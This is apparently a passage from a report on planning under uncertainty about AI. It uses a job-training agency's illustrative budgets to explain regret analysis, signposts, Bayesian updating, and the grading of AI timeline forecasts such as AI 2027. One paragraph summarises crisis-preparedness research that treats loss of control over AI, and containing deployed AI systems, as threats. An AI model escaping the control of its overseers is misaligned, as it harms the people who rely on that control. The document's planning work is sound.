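The board considers three plans. The old plan puts 80 million into long courses and 20 million into short ones. A mixed plan puts 40 million into long courses and 35 million into short ones, and keeps 25 million in reserve. A fast-change plan, for a board that expects rapid transformation, puts 10 million into long courses and 40 million into short ones, and keeps 50 million in reserve. The plans and all their results are illustrative.

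The staff count extra people in work, meaning people who have a job at the end of 2031 and would not have had one without the agency. Local colleges can teach at most 40 million worth of long courses in health and care, so only the old plan also has to pay for long courses in accounting and other office work. Each million spent on office courses puts 12 extra people in work if accounting vacancies hold up and 2 if they halve. The agency put the chance of halving at 25% in "stall and crash", so the average there is 75% × 12 + 25% × 2 = 9.5 extra people per million.

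| Extra people in work per million | Stall and crash | Stall without a crash | Crash with continued progress | Gradual adoption | Rapid transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long courses, health and care | 13 | 15 | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| Long courses, office work | 9.5 | 7 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 3 |
| Short courses | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Reserve, spent from 2029 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The reserve does best if office jobs disappear quickly, because by 2029 the agency can see which employers are still hiring. If AI progress stalls, the reserve mostly keeps people waiting.

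These rates give each plan's result. Under gradual adoption, for example, the mixed plan puts 40 × 12 + 35 × 9 + 25 × 6 = 945 extra people in work. The next table shows in brackets each plan's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best of the three plans in that scenario. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), which ranks climate policies by regret, phrases regret as a question: "how much better could we have done?"

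| Scenario | Weight | Old plan | Mixed plan | Fast-change plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall and crash | 15% | 1,080 (0) | 1,010 (70) | 840 (240) |
| Stall without a crash | 5% | 1,060 (5) | 1,065 (0) | 810 (255) |
| Crash with continued progress | 15% | 740 (110) | 825 (25) | 850 (0) |
| Continued progress with gradual adoption | 25% | 1,040 (0) | 945 (95) | 780 (260) |
| Rapid transformation | 25% | 420 (280) | 600 (100) | 700 (0) |
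| **Expected result** | | 813 | 841 | 781 |
| **Largest regret** | | 280 | 100 | 260 |
| **Worst result** | | 420 | 600 | 700 |

To get each plan's expected result, the agency multiplies the plan's result in each scenario by that scenario's weight, adds these up and divides by 85%, because it has no results for the remaining 15%. The mixed plan has the best expected result. To overtake it, the old plan would have to beat it by about 160 people in the remaining 15%, and the old plan's biggest lead in any of the five scenarios is 95.

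The mixed plan also has the smallest maximum regret. Choosing a plan on that basis ignores the weights, which protects the board from bad weights but also means ignoring good evidence. If the board had strong evidence that rapid transformation had only a 5% chance, the old plan would have the highest expected result, but a board minimizing maximum regret would still choose the mixed plan.

The result of the regret rule also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose a board member proposes keeping all 100 million in reserve. That plan has the lowest expected result of the four (759) and a maximum regret of 465, so the agency would not choose it under either rule. But it would put 900 people in work in rapid transformation, which raises the mixed plan's regret there from 100 to 300. The fast-change plan's maximum regret is still 260, which is now the lowest, although neither plan has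 changed. The agency should therefore agree on a list of serious options before it calculates regrets.

A board that cared only about the worst result would choose the fast-change plan, even though it ranks last among the three plans in three of the five scenarios. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, finds that this rule is often too conservative.

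### The weight at which the choice changes

Board members may never agree on 25% for rapid transformation, so the staff calculate how far that weight would have to move to change the choice. They keep the remainder at 15% and the other four scenarios in their present proportions. On average across those four, the old plan puts 35 more people in work than the mixed plan. In rapid transformation, the mixed plan puts 180 more in work. The two plans tie at

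weight = 85% × 35 ÷ (35 + 180) = 14%

The fast-change plan beats the mixed plan by 100 in rapid transformation and trails it by an average of 126 in the other scenarios. The two plans therefore tie when the probability of rapid transformation is 85% × 126 ÷ (126 + 100) = 47%.

The mixed plan therefore has the highest expected result for any weight between 14% and 47%. The most sceptical of the agency's three advisers implied a weight of about 14%, which would make the old and mixed plans nearly equal, and the boldest implied 41%. The agency can set its budget without waiting for the advisers to agree about automated research.

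The agency merged two versions of "stall and crash" into one, so it also has to check the version in which employers adopt AI quickly. If accounting vacancies have a 60% chance of halving in that version, the old plan's result falls from 1,080 to 940, below the mixed plan's 1,010.

### Three methods for testing a plan

Robust decision making, a method from RAND, centers on finding the conditions in which a plan fails. Lempert (2025), one of its developers, writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that it aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan in thousands of possible futures and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan and test it again. People who disagree about the future can still agree on a plan this way, because they don't have to agree on a forecast first.

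Seven American states and the US Bureau of Reclamation used the method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. They tested their existing management of the river in 23,508 futures with different streamflows, demands and operating rules. Supplies to the lower states were at risk if the long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges of the Coming 50 Years* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) reports that saving water in cities and on farms consistently helped, as did desalinating groundwater.

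Later work on the same river compared fixed plans with adjustable ones. Carrying on as before led to large regrets in dry futures, as did building everything at once in wet ones. Plans that added measures only as conditions worsened avoided both extremes. But in many of the driest futures, none of the measures in the study was enough, so even the adjustable plans were not robust in every future.

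The adaptive pathways approach focuses more on the order of decisions. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, use the term "adaptation tipping point" for the moment when a measure no longer meets its goals. Planners draw possible measures as lines on a chart resembling a metro map, with time or changing conditions along one axis, and mark the points where they could switch from one measure to another. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), which proposed the method, advises planners to commit to short-term actions and set up a framework for choosing later ones.

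The Dutch Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands from floods and water shortages, works this way. It separates the decisions it must take now from those that can wait for the next periodic review or longer. Every year, a group of specialists advises it on new findings that could affect its plans. Their warning that sea-level rise might be accelerating led the government to start a research programme in 2019. The Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management* gives the example of strengthening the coast with sand. If conditions change, engineers can add more or less sand, or put it somewhere else, which they couldn't do with a concrete wall. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues judge the approach effective in Dutch and British flood planning, though some of them worked on those programmes.

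For the agency, an accounting course reaches its tipping point when it produces more graduates than there are vacancies. The agency could then rewrite its short courses or spend the reserve under the mixed plan, whereas under the old plan it would have only 20 million in short courses to adjust.

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War, when many of the assumptions behind those plans no longer held. The method requires only a written plan and people willing to challenge it, not a computer model. They list every assumption that would make the plan fail if it were wrong, including unwritten ones, and ask which could break during the plan's lifetime. For each of these, they look for a shaping action, which makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a hedging action, which limits the damage if it doesn't.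 They also choose an early warning sign to watch for.

The method reveals a weakness in the mixed plan that has nothing to do with AI forecasts. The plan assumes that the treasury will let the agency keep unspent money. If the treasury is short of cash in "crash with continued progress" and takes the reserve back, the mixed plan's result in that scenario falls from 825 to 600, and its expected result from 841 to 801, below the old plan's 813. As a shaping action, the agency could get the treasury's written agreement before January 2027 that it can carry the money over. As a hedge, the agency could commit part of the reserve to cancellable college contracts.

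### The value of waiting

The mixed plan drops long accounting courses, but the agency could put off that decision for a year. Waiting is useful only if the agency might learn something that would change its choice and the better choice would make up for the lost year.

Suppose the agency has 10 million that could go to accounting courses, and there is an even chance that vacancies will halve (the figures are again illustrative). The agency can commit to the two-year course, spend the money on short courses, or wait a year and then choose between them. It can also start a split course now. The first year teaches skills that many employers need, such as handling records and dealing with clients, and the agency then decides whether students continue with accounting or switch.

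| Choice in January 2027 | People in work if vacancies hold up | People in work if vacancies halve | Average if the year's evidence is always right | Average if it is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year accounting course | 120 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Short courses | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Wait, then choose | 100 | 70 | 85 | 77 |
| Split course | 112 | 70 | 91 | 82 |

The last column allows for mistakes. If the agency waits and then starts the accounting course just as vacancies fall, only 15 people find work. If it wrongly continues the split course, 20 do. If it gives up on accounting when it should have carried on, 70 find work in either case.

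If a year's evidence is conclusive, waiting for it is better than either committing to accounting or starting short courses immediately. If the evidence is wrong one time in five, waiting is worse than the short courses. The evidence would have to be right about 88% of the time for waiting to be as good. Evidence about AI is rarely that reliable after a single year. In the earlier example, even a halving of the pace of progress had only an 84% chance of showing up clearly within 12 months.

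The split course does best in the last two columns because students start learning immediately and the agency can still change its mind with little loss. But that depends on the first year being useful to students who switch. If they had to start again, and only 45 of them found work, the average would be about 79 even with perfect evidence, and the agency should choose short courses.

### Should planners act mainly on short timelines?

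Some people who work on AI risk argue that planners should act mostly as if short timelines were correct, even if they think these are unlikely. They reason that today's actions matter most if transformation comes soon. Governments can prepare later if it is 20 years away, but only what they start now can help if it is three years away.

Planners should set priorities by multiplying the probability of each future by the difference their action would make in it, not by probability alone. An action that helps 500 people in a future with a 20% chance is worth as much as one that helps 125 people in a future with an 80% chance.

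Sarma and colleagues also argue against preparing late. Retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that starts only after mass job losses will leave workers unprotected when they most need help. Some early preparation is useful even if transformation comes late. Technical staff who can evaluate AI systems, for instance, would be useful in 2050 as well as in 2030.

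But acting urgently may not help. Sarma and colleagues also warn that if AI automates much cognitive work at once, comparable new jobs may not appear soon enough for retraining to help. The agency assumed that its reserve would put 9 people in work per million in rapid transformation. If the true figure were 4, the mixed plan would beat the fast-change plan even in that scenario, by 475 to 450, so the fast-change plan would not be justified however likely the agency thought short timelines were. The agency might do more good in that future by helping the treasury design income support.

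Preparing for something that doesn't happen also does harm. If adoption is gradual, the fast-change plan leaves 260 people out of work whom the old plan would have helped. Nobody would know who they were, so the board would probably never hear from them. Sarma and colleagues note that the harms of excessive precaution are often spread out and delayed, which makes them easy to underestimate. They add that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a catastrophe it might prevent.

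The agency could also lose credibility. If it tells the public in 2027 that office jobs may vanish by 2029, many people will take this as a prediction, even if the agency said the chance was 25%. If those jobs are still there in 2029, the treasury may ignore a better-founded warning in 2030. The agency can reduce this risk by publishing the probability and explaining what it would do if the jobs lasted.

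A focus on short timelines can also displace work that takes longer to produce results. Suppose a three-year project to train new teachers is worth 100 if transformation comes after 2030 and nothing if it comes sooner, while a quick substitute is worth 30 either way. With even odds, the teacher training is worth 50. The substitute is better only if the chance of early transformation is above 70%, but someone who treats the median date as a deadline would abandon the training once that chance reached 50%.

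Sarma and colleagues avoid an all-or-nothing choice by sorting policies according to how much they depend on AI timelines. Technical expertise in government and forums for international coordination are worthwhile on any timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short, and a wait-and-see approach to the workforce makes sense only if they are long.

Sarma and colleagues also suggest a different basis for timing in each field. Security policy should respond to what an AI system can demonstrably do before anyone releases it, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. After a workshop with Canadian officials in March 2025, Cass-Beggs and da Mota similarly argue in *AI National Security Scenarios* that governments should prepare now for AI that matches or exceeds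 human abilities within five years. Sarma and colleagues say support for research and innovation should continue whatever the timeline, while labour-market policy can respond to job losses and wage changes as they happen, provided the means to respond already exist.

For the agency, this means preparing to expand before it needs to, but paying for most of the extra places only when vacancies fall. It could spend a few million now on recruiting teachers, agreeing standby contracts with colleges and obtaining any legal powers it lacks. Short timelines are a strong reason to start this preparation, which takes years, but a much weaker reason to cancel courses that would help people in most of the other scenarios.

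### How governments have tested policies against AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science advises British officials to ask what each of its scenarios would mean for their field, whether a policy would still achieve its aims in that scenario, and how well the policy would withstand a sudden shock. It reports that officials across government have used the scenarios to stress-test policies. That shows demand for the scenarios, but not that the tests changed any policies.

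Crisis exercises have produced more specific results. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals had used a government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so putting pressure on the first developer no longer solved the problem. Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks.

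Similar exercises in the United States concerned AI-designed viruses. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants, whose recommendations depended on their answers to a few questions, such as whether AI fundamentally changed biological threats or only made existing ones worse. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Both sets of exercises show what participants thought they would need, and only a real crisis or a later test could show whether they were right. SecurityWeek reported that the US cyber agency CISA planned to turn the lessons of its first AI exercise into a playbook and test the playbook in a second exercise.

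Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) are more systematic in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They built eight scenarios for each of four extreme threats, including loss of control over AI and AI-assisted cyberattacks, and asked what a government would need to be able to do in each. They then ranked these abilities by several rules, much as the agency compared its budgets. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules, which suggests that a government could start on them before agreeing on its attitude to risk. But when the researchers counted only abilities that could decisively change the outcome, containing AI systems already in use came first. These results are tentative because the researchers rated the abilities themselves and covered only 13 of the 65.

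Planners can also fit their preparations too closely to a favourite scenario. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The resulting preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with Covid-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the emergency agency FEMA were about terrorism, which skewed FEMA's list of necessary capabilities towards that threat.

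In other cases, officials read the scenarios and carry on as before, as most of Shell's managers did in 1972. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments underuse AI scenarios because nobody turns them into a list of what the state must be able to do. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026), for instance, offers four scenarios to make officials question their assumptions but gives no specific policy guidance, so officials still have to work out which budget or rule to change.

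The agency can test its plan in an afternoon by having staff act out a scenario set in March 2028, when AI shares have just fallen by 40%. They have to name the person who can release the reserve, the courses it would pay for and the date those courses would start. If the treasury has to approve the spending and usually takes nine months, the reserve can't pay for any places that autumn, and the board should get the approval rule changed before it signs the budget.

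## Setting signposts, updating and grading the scenarios

The agency's mixed plan keeps 25 million in reserve, but that money is useful only if the agency notices in time which scenario it is in. To do that, it needs signposts, which are observable measures with thresholds set in advance.

### Choosing what to watch

A signpost has to turn out differently in different scenarios. Another record score on an AI test would be likely in all five, because capability keeps growing even in a stall. The signpost also has to be available before the decision. If new places must open in September 2029 and the treasury takes nine months to approve the spending, a figure published in March 2029 is too late.

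A signpost should also be hard to game, and gaming doesn't require dishonesty. For example, a developer can report far more revenue without any new customers if it starts counting its partners' sales in full. Tests of AI can also become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so they recommend combining several imperfect measures.

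They also suggest rethinking long timelines if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Outsiders could check the first by giving AI such a project, but checking the second requires company records, which even METR could not publish in full.

The agency considers five candidates (the entries are its own judgements, for illustration).

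| Candidate | What it separates | When it arrives | How easy it is to game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new record on a public AI test | Almost nothing | At once | Easy: developers can train for the test |
| Half of AI research automated | Rapid transformation from the rest | Possibly months late | Easy: companies choose the definition |
| Capital expenditure of the four largest cloud companies | Crashes from the rest | Within weeks of each quarter's end | Hard: false accounts are illegal |
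| AI's results on the books of 20 local firms | Stalls from the rest | When the agency chooses | Hard: developers have never seen the books |
| Vacancies for accounting technicians | Fast adoption from gradual | Monthly, but after employers have stopped hiring | Fairly hard |

It uses cloud spending and the local firms' accounts as signposts, and also tracks vacancies. Financial measures alone can't show whether the technology has stalled.

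### Fixing the numbers beforehand

In January 2027 the agency writes down two events to check at its review in January 2029. The financial event is that the four cloud companies' combined capital expenditure is lower in July to September 2028 than in the same months of 2027. The technical event is that the best available AI passes a bookkeeping test in late 2028. It keeps the books of 20 local firms for a month, and passes if an accountant finds nothing to correct at 15 or more of them.

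The agency also writes down how likely each event is in each scenario, because people judge the strength of evidence badly once they have seen it. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Without these written estimates, a board would probably overreact to a bad week for AI shares and underreact to a clear result in the accounts trial.

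The staff get these probabilities from the routes behind each scenario. They think AI has a 20% chance of passing the trial if capability stalls, 60% if progress continues and 90% if it accelerates. About 70% of the probability of rapid transformation comes from routes where progress accelerates and the rest from routes where it continues, so AI's chance of passing in that scenario is 70% × 90% + 30% × 60%, or about 80%.

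Even a threshold set in advance can cause arguments if checking it takes judgement. Anthropic and METR could read the same records and disagree about whether the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold. One accountant with a set of accounts could check whether the agency's two events had happened.

### One update and the budget it changes

Suppose that cloud spending falls in 2028 and the AI passes the trial. All the figures here are illustrative.

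| Scenario | Weight in January 2027 | Chance that spending falls | Weight after spending falls | Chance that AI passes | Weight after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall and crash | 15% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 12% |
| Stall without a crash | 5% | 10% | 2% | 20% | 1% |
| Crash with continued progress | 15% | 50% | 30% | 60% | 36% |
| Continued progress with gradual adoption | 25% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 14% |
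| Rapid transformation | 25% | 15% | 15% | 80% | 24% |
| Remainder | 15% | 20% | 12% | 50% | 12% |

To update, the agency multiplies each weight by the chance of what happened and divides by the total. For stall and crash, 15% × 50% is 7.5%. The six products add up to 24.75%, so the new weight is 7.5 ÷ 24.75, or 30%. (Rounding keeps the columns from adding up to exactly 100%.)

After the fall in spending, the two crash scenarios are still equally likely, at 30% each. The result of the accounts trial then makes crash with continued progress three times as likely as stall and crash.

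The staff then apply the new weights to their earlier estimates of what each million achieves. They assume those estimates still hold and again leave out the remainder.

| Extra people in work per million | Weights of January 2027 | Spending falls, AI passes | Spending falls, AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long courses, office work | 6.9 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| Short courses | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Reserve | 7.6 | 8.2 | 7.6 |

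The agency now has a reason to move money between short courses and the reserve, which it did not have in January 2027. It takes 10 million of the 21 million it had planned to spend on short courses from 2029 to 2031 and adds it to the reserve, which should put about 7 more people in work. The gain is small, but the board member's proposal to respond to the crash by moving 10 million from the reserve into accounting courses would have left about 18 fewer people in work.

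If the AI had failed the trial, stall and crash would have risen to 48%, and the agency would have moved 10 million the other way, from the reserve into short courses.

The calculation assumes that, within each scenario, one event doesn't make the other more or less likely. If a shortage of money led developers to withdraw their most expensive models, the AI might fail the trial for financial reasons, and the agency would be counting the same evidence twice.

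The absence of an expected signpost is also evidence, and can count against one date and in favour of a later one. Greenblatt had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible. When it didn't appear, Greenblatt became less confident that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. Steady growth in time horizons that year was a reason to think full automation by 2033 more likely, though Greenblatt did not think it outweighed the absence of faster progress.

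### False alarms

The more often an agency checks a noisy measure, the more false alarms it gets. Suppose it raises the alarm whenever a month's accounting vacancies are a fifth below the previous year's. In ordinary times, this happens by chance in 5% of months. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

Suppose also that a lasting fall has a 10% chance of starting in any year, and would set off the alarm 90% of the time. The chance that an alarm is real is then

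(10% × 90%) ÷ (10% × 90% + 90% × 46%) = 18%

More than four alarms in five are false, although the measure looks accurate in any single month. If the agency waits for two bad months in a row, the yearly chance of a false alarm falls to about 3%. Even if this stricter rule catches only 80% of lasting falls, about three-quarters of its alarms are real. However, it delays the alarm by a month, and it helps less if bad months cluster, for instance because one large employer has frozen hiring until the summer.

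The accounts trial is also noisy. An AI that can handle 60% of all local firms has a 13% chance of passing with 15 or more out of 20, because the agency might happen to pick easy firms. One that can handle 80% has a 20% chance of failing. Testing more firms would reduce both errors, but the agency has to pay an accountant to check every set of books.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

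The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts, and its reasons for changing them, more often than almost anyone else in the field. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but it was not their median. If a forecaster gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%.

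*Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's writers, explains that project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. Others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
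|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestones changed over time. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second milestone is harder to reach, so the move in November was larger than the difference between the dates.

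The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, gave earlier dates mainly because of the time horizon. New models had stayed on the fast trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

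By August the team had a second method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now and 20 for an automated coder, with a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the team derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, brings the date forward to November 2027. The forecast therefore depends on how accurately employees judge their own speed.

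The team's methods gave fairly similar results in August, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident. METR's report on Anthropic came out three months later. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this had been less than 4%. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

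Their simplest extrapolations put the researcher's arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their full model in which AI's speed-up had reached 1.7 by November 2026, and the median arrival date in those runs was February 2027. This applies Bayes' rule, but it relies on a small share of the runs from a model that had just failed. Lifland and colleagues reached no strong conclusions about what had gone wrong, so the runs they kept may have matched the evidence for the wrong reasons. The date also moved later when they required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May too.

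### Objections to the November change

Tadepalli (2026, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then decided that people were updating too quickly. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of faster progress, but had not ruled out faster growth in compute for experiments. Doubling the compute for experiments would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. A company would probably give more compute to researchers who were becoming more productive, so Tadepalli expects the extra compute to matter about as much as AI's own contribution.

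Tadepalli also checked the speed-up against what people would give up for it. If AI made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to use the latest AI instead of an older model. The same calculation then gives a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The companies may differ, but this is a good reason to distrust the larger figures.

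The report on Anthropic concerned AI research, but superintelligence also requires AI to master work where data is scarce and success is hard to measure. Tadepalli argues that someone who expects progress to stall on such work has learned little from the report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also separates the two questions but draws more from the evidence. He sees a strong case for earlier automation of AI research and a moderate case that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

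Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the project moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting, but also complains that many of these updates were due months earlier. Both complaints could be right if people ignored a steady stream of evidence and then updated sharply when a trusted organisation confirmed it.

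### Is it a fault to keep revising?

Five sets of dates in twenty months may look like guesswork, but a forecaster who never moves is ignoring the evidence. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, worked out how much movement is reasonable. For an event with probability *p*, they define

uncertainty = *p* × (1 − *p*)

movement = the sum of the squared changes in *p*

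If someone updates correctly, the movement in their beliefs should on average equal the fall in their uncertainty. In Augenblick and Rabin's example, a person tosses two fair coins in turn and tracks the chance that both land heads.

| Result | Chance of two heads | How often | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, then heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/4 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, then tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/4 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
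| Tails, then either | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/2 | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16. Uncertainty starts at 25% × 75%, also 3/16, and ends at zero. Someone who keeps swinging between 25% and 75% adds 1/4 to their movement with each swing, with no fall in uncertainty to justify it.

A single case proves little. In the agency's update, the chance of rapid transformation fell from 25% to 15% and then rose to 24%. That is a movement of 0.018, while uncertainty fell by only 0.004, even though the agency followed Bayes' rule at both steps. For one series that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's refined bound requires a movement above 2.69, or eleven swings between 25% and 75%, to reject rational updating at the usual 95% level.

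The test is more useful across many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do so on others. The test can detect both overreaction to news, which causes too much movement, and clinging to an earlier view, which causes too little.

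This test doesn't work on the AI Futures Project's median dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that a series of expected values, unlike a series of probabilities, can swing by any amount without breaking the rule, because nobody knows how large a swing is normal. Median dates have the same problem. The project would need to publish the probability of one fixed event with each update, such as an automated coder before 2029. If it had published 55%, 40%, 55%, 70% and 90% (invented figures), the movement would be 0.11 and the fall in uncertainty 0.16, so the series would show no sign of excess movement even though it changed direction.

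The direction of revisions is another clue, because several in the same direction may mean that the first was too small. The project's dates moved later once, then earlier three times in a row. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, the last three would all go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the project updates too slowly. The dates are also not fully comparable. In August the team decided to forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, whereas some earlier forecasts had allowed for slowdowns.

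Probabilities are easier to change than budgets, so the agency can update its scenario weights every quarter and move money only when the gain clearly exceeds the cost of rewriting contracts. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, so the agency's yearly budget review needs an emergency procedure.

### Grading *AI 2027*

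In February 2026, two of the scenario's writers graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They calculated how fast each measure had moved as a percentage of the predicted pace, and put overall progress at about 65%.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
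| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Size of the largest training run | Substantial growth | Probably little growth since February 2025 |

At 65% of the story's pace, an event that it placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen in about May 2028. In July the writers added a note that newer data put the pace nearer 75%, which would move the event to December 2027.

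They disclosed choices that would have changed the grade. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories raised it to 75%. Their originally published curve for the 80% time horizon contained an error, so they could compare reality with either the original or the corrected version. One comparison put the time horizon slightly ahead of schedule, at 104%, and the other put it well behind, at 66%. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research when the story began, which made the story look further behind schedule.

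By August the range was 70% to 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the team had dropped old predictions from the calculation, including those for the mid-2025 tests on which progress had been slow. There are good reasons to concentrate on recent data, but people who grade themselves can easily justify a change that raises their score. The team did report its failures. Its biggest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, and China had not merged its AI projects as the story described.

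*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's post from autumn 2025, graded the scenario more generously. It judged that reality was only about a month behind and that everything due by August had essentially happened by the end of September. But a one-month delay over the first five months is a pace of 83%, so the two grades are closer than they sound. Naam is much harsher, noting that at an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizon is 111 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work.

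The team offered *AI 2027* as a fast case, so events should usually move more slowly, and a pace below 100% doesn't show that the team's forecasts were wrong. Good grades for 2025 also provide little evidence about the part of the story that matters most. People who expected AI to spread slowly also expected better coding agents and higher revenue that year, so those results had a likelihood ratio close to one. The predictions that set *AI 2027* apart are about what happens once AI does most AI research.

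### Grading the British scenarios of 2023

In 2023, the Government Office for Science wrote its first five scenarios for 2030, so any grade is provisional. It gave them no probabilities, so a grader can't score them the way *AI 2027* was scored, but can check whether events have begun to resemble any of them and whether the set missed something important.

| Scenario | What it described | Events to late 2026 |
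|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Highly capable open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents | Partly: open-weight models improved greatly, but the leading models stayed private |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies use capable but narrow AI to automate work, and the public objects | Partly: general models drove the change, and the evidence on jobs is mixed |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, some run by authoritarian states, and more tools for malicious use | Partly: China came to lead in open-weight models, but the best systems are far more than moderately capable |
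| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Highly general AI spreads quickly and becomes impossible to evaluate fully | Closest on capability: the best models have outgrown many tests |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than expected, investors lose interest and uptake is mixed | Wrong so far on progress and investment, right about uneven uptake |

The uncertainties in the 2023 scenarios were well chosen, since the 2026 edition kept them. But the Government Office for Science had to rewrite all the evidence behind them after large rises in AI capability and investment, the release of a cheaply trained model by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, and a shift in American policy from safety towards growth. The office had warned in 2023 that parts of its report might soon be out of date.

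Partial matches are weak evidence that the scenarios were good, because five broad scenarios ranging from disappointment to near-uncontrollable AI will resemble almost any future in some respect. The office that wrote them also judged which parts still held. The most useful failure was a specific omission in the first set, which had no separate measure of job losses. The second set added one.

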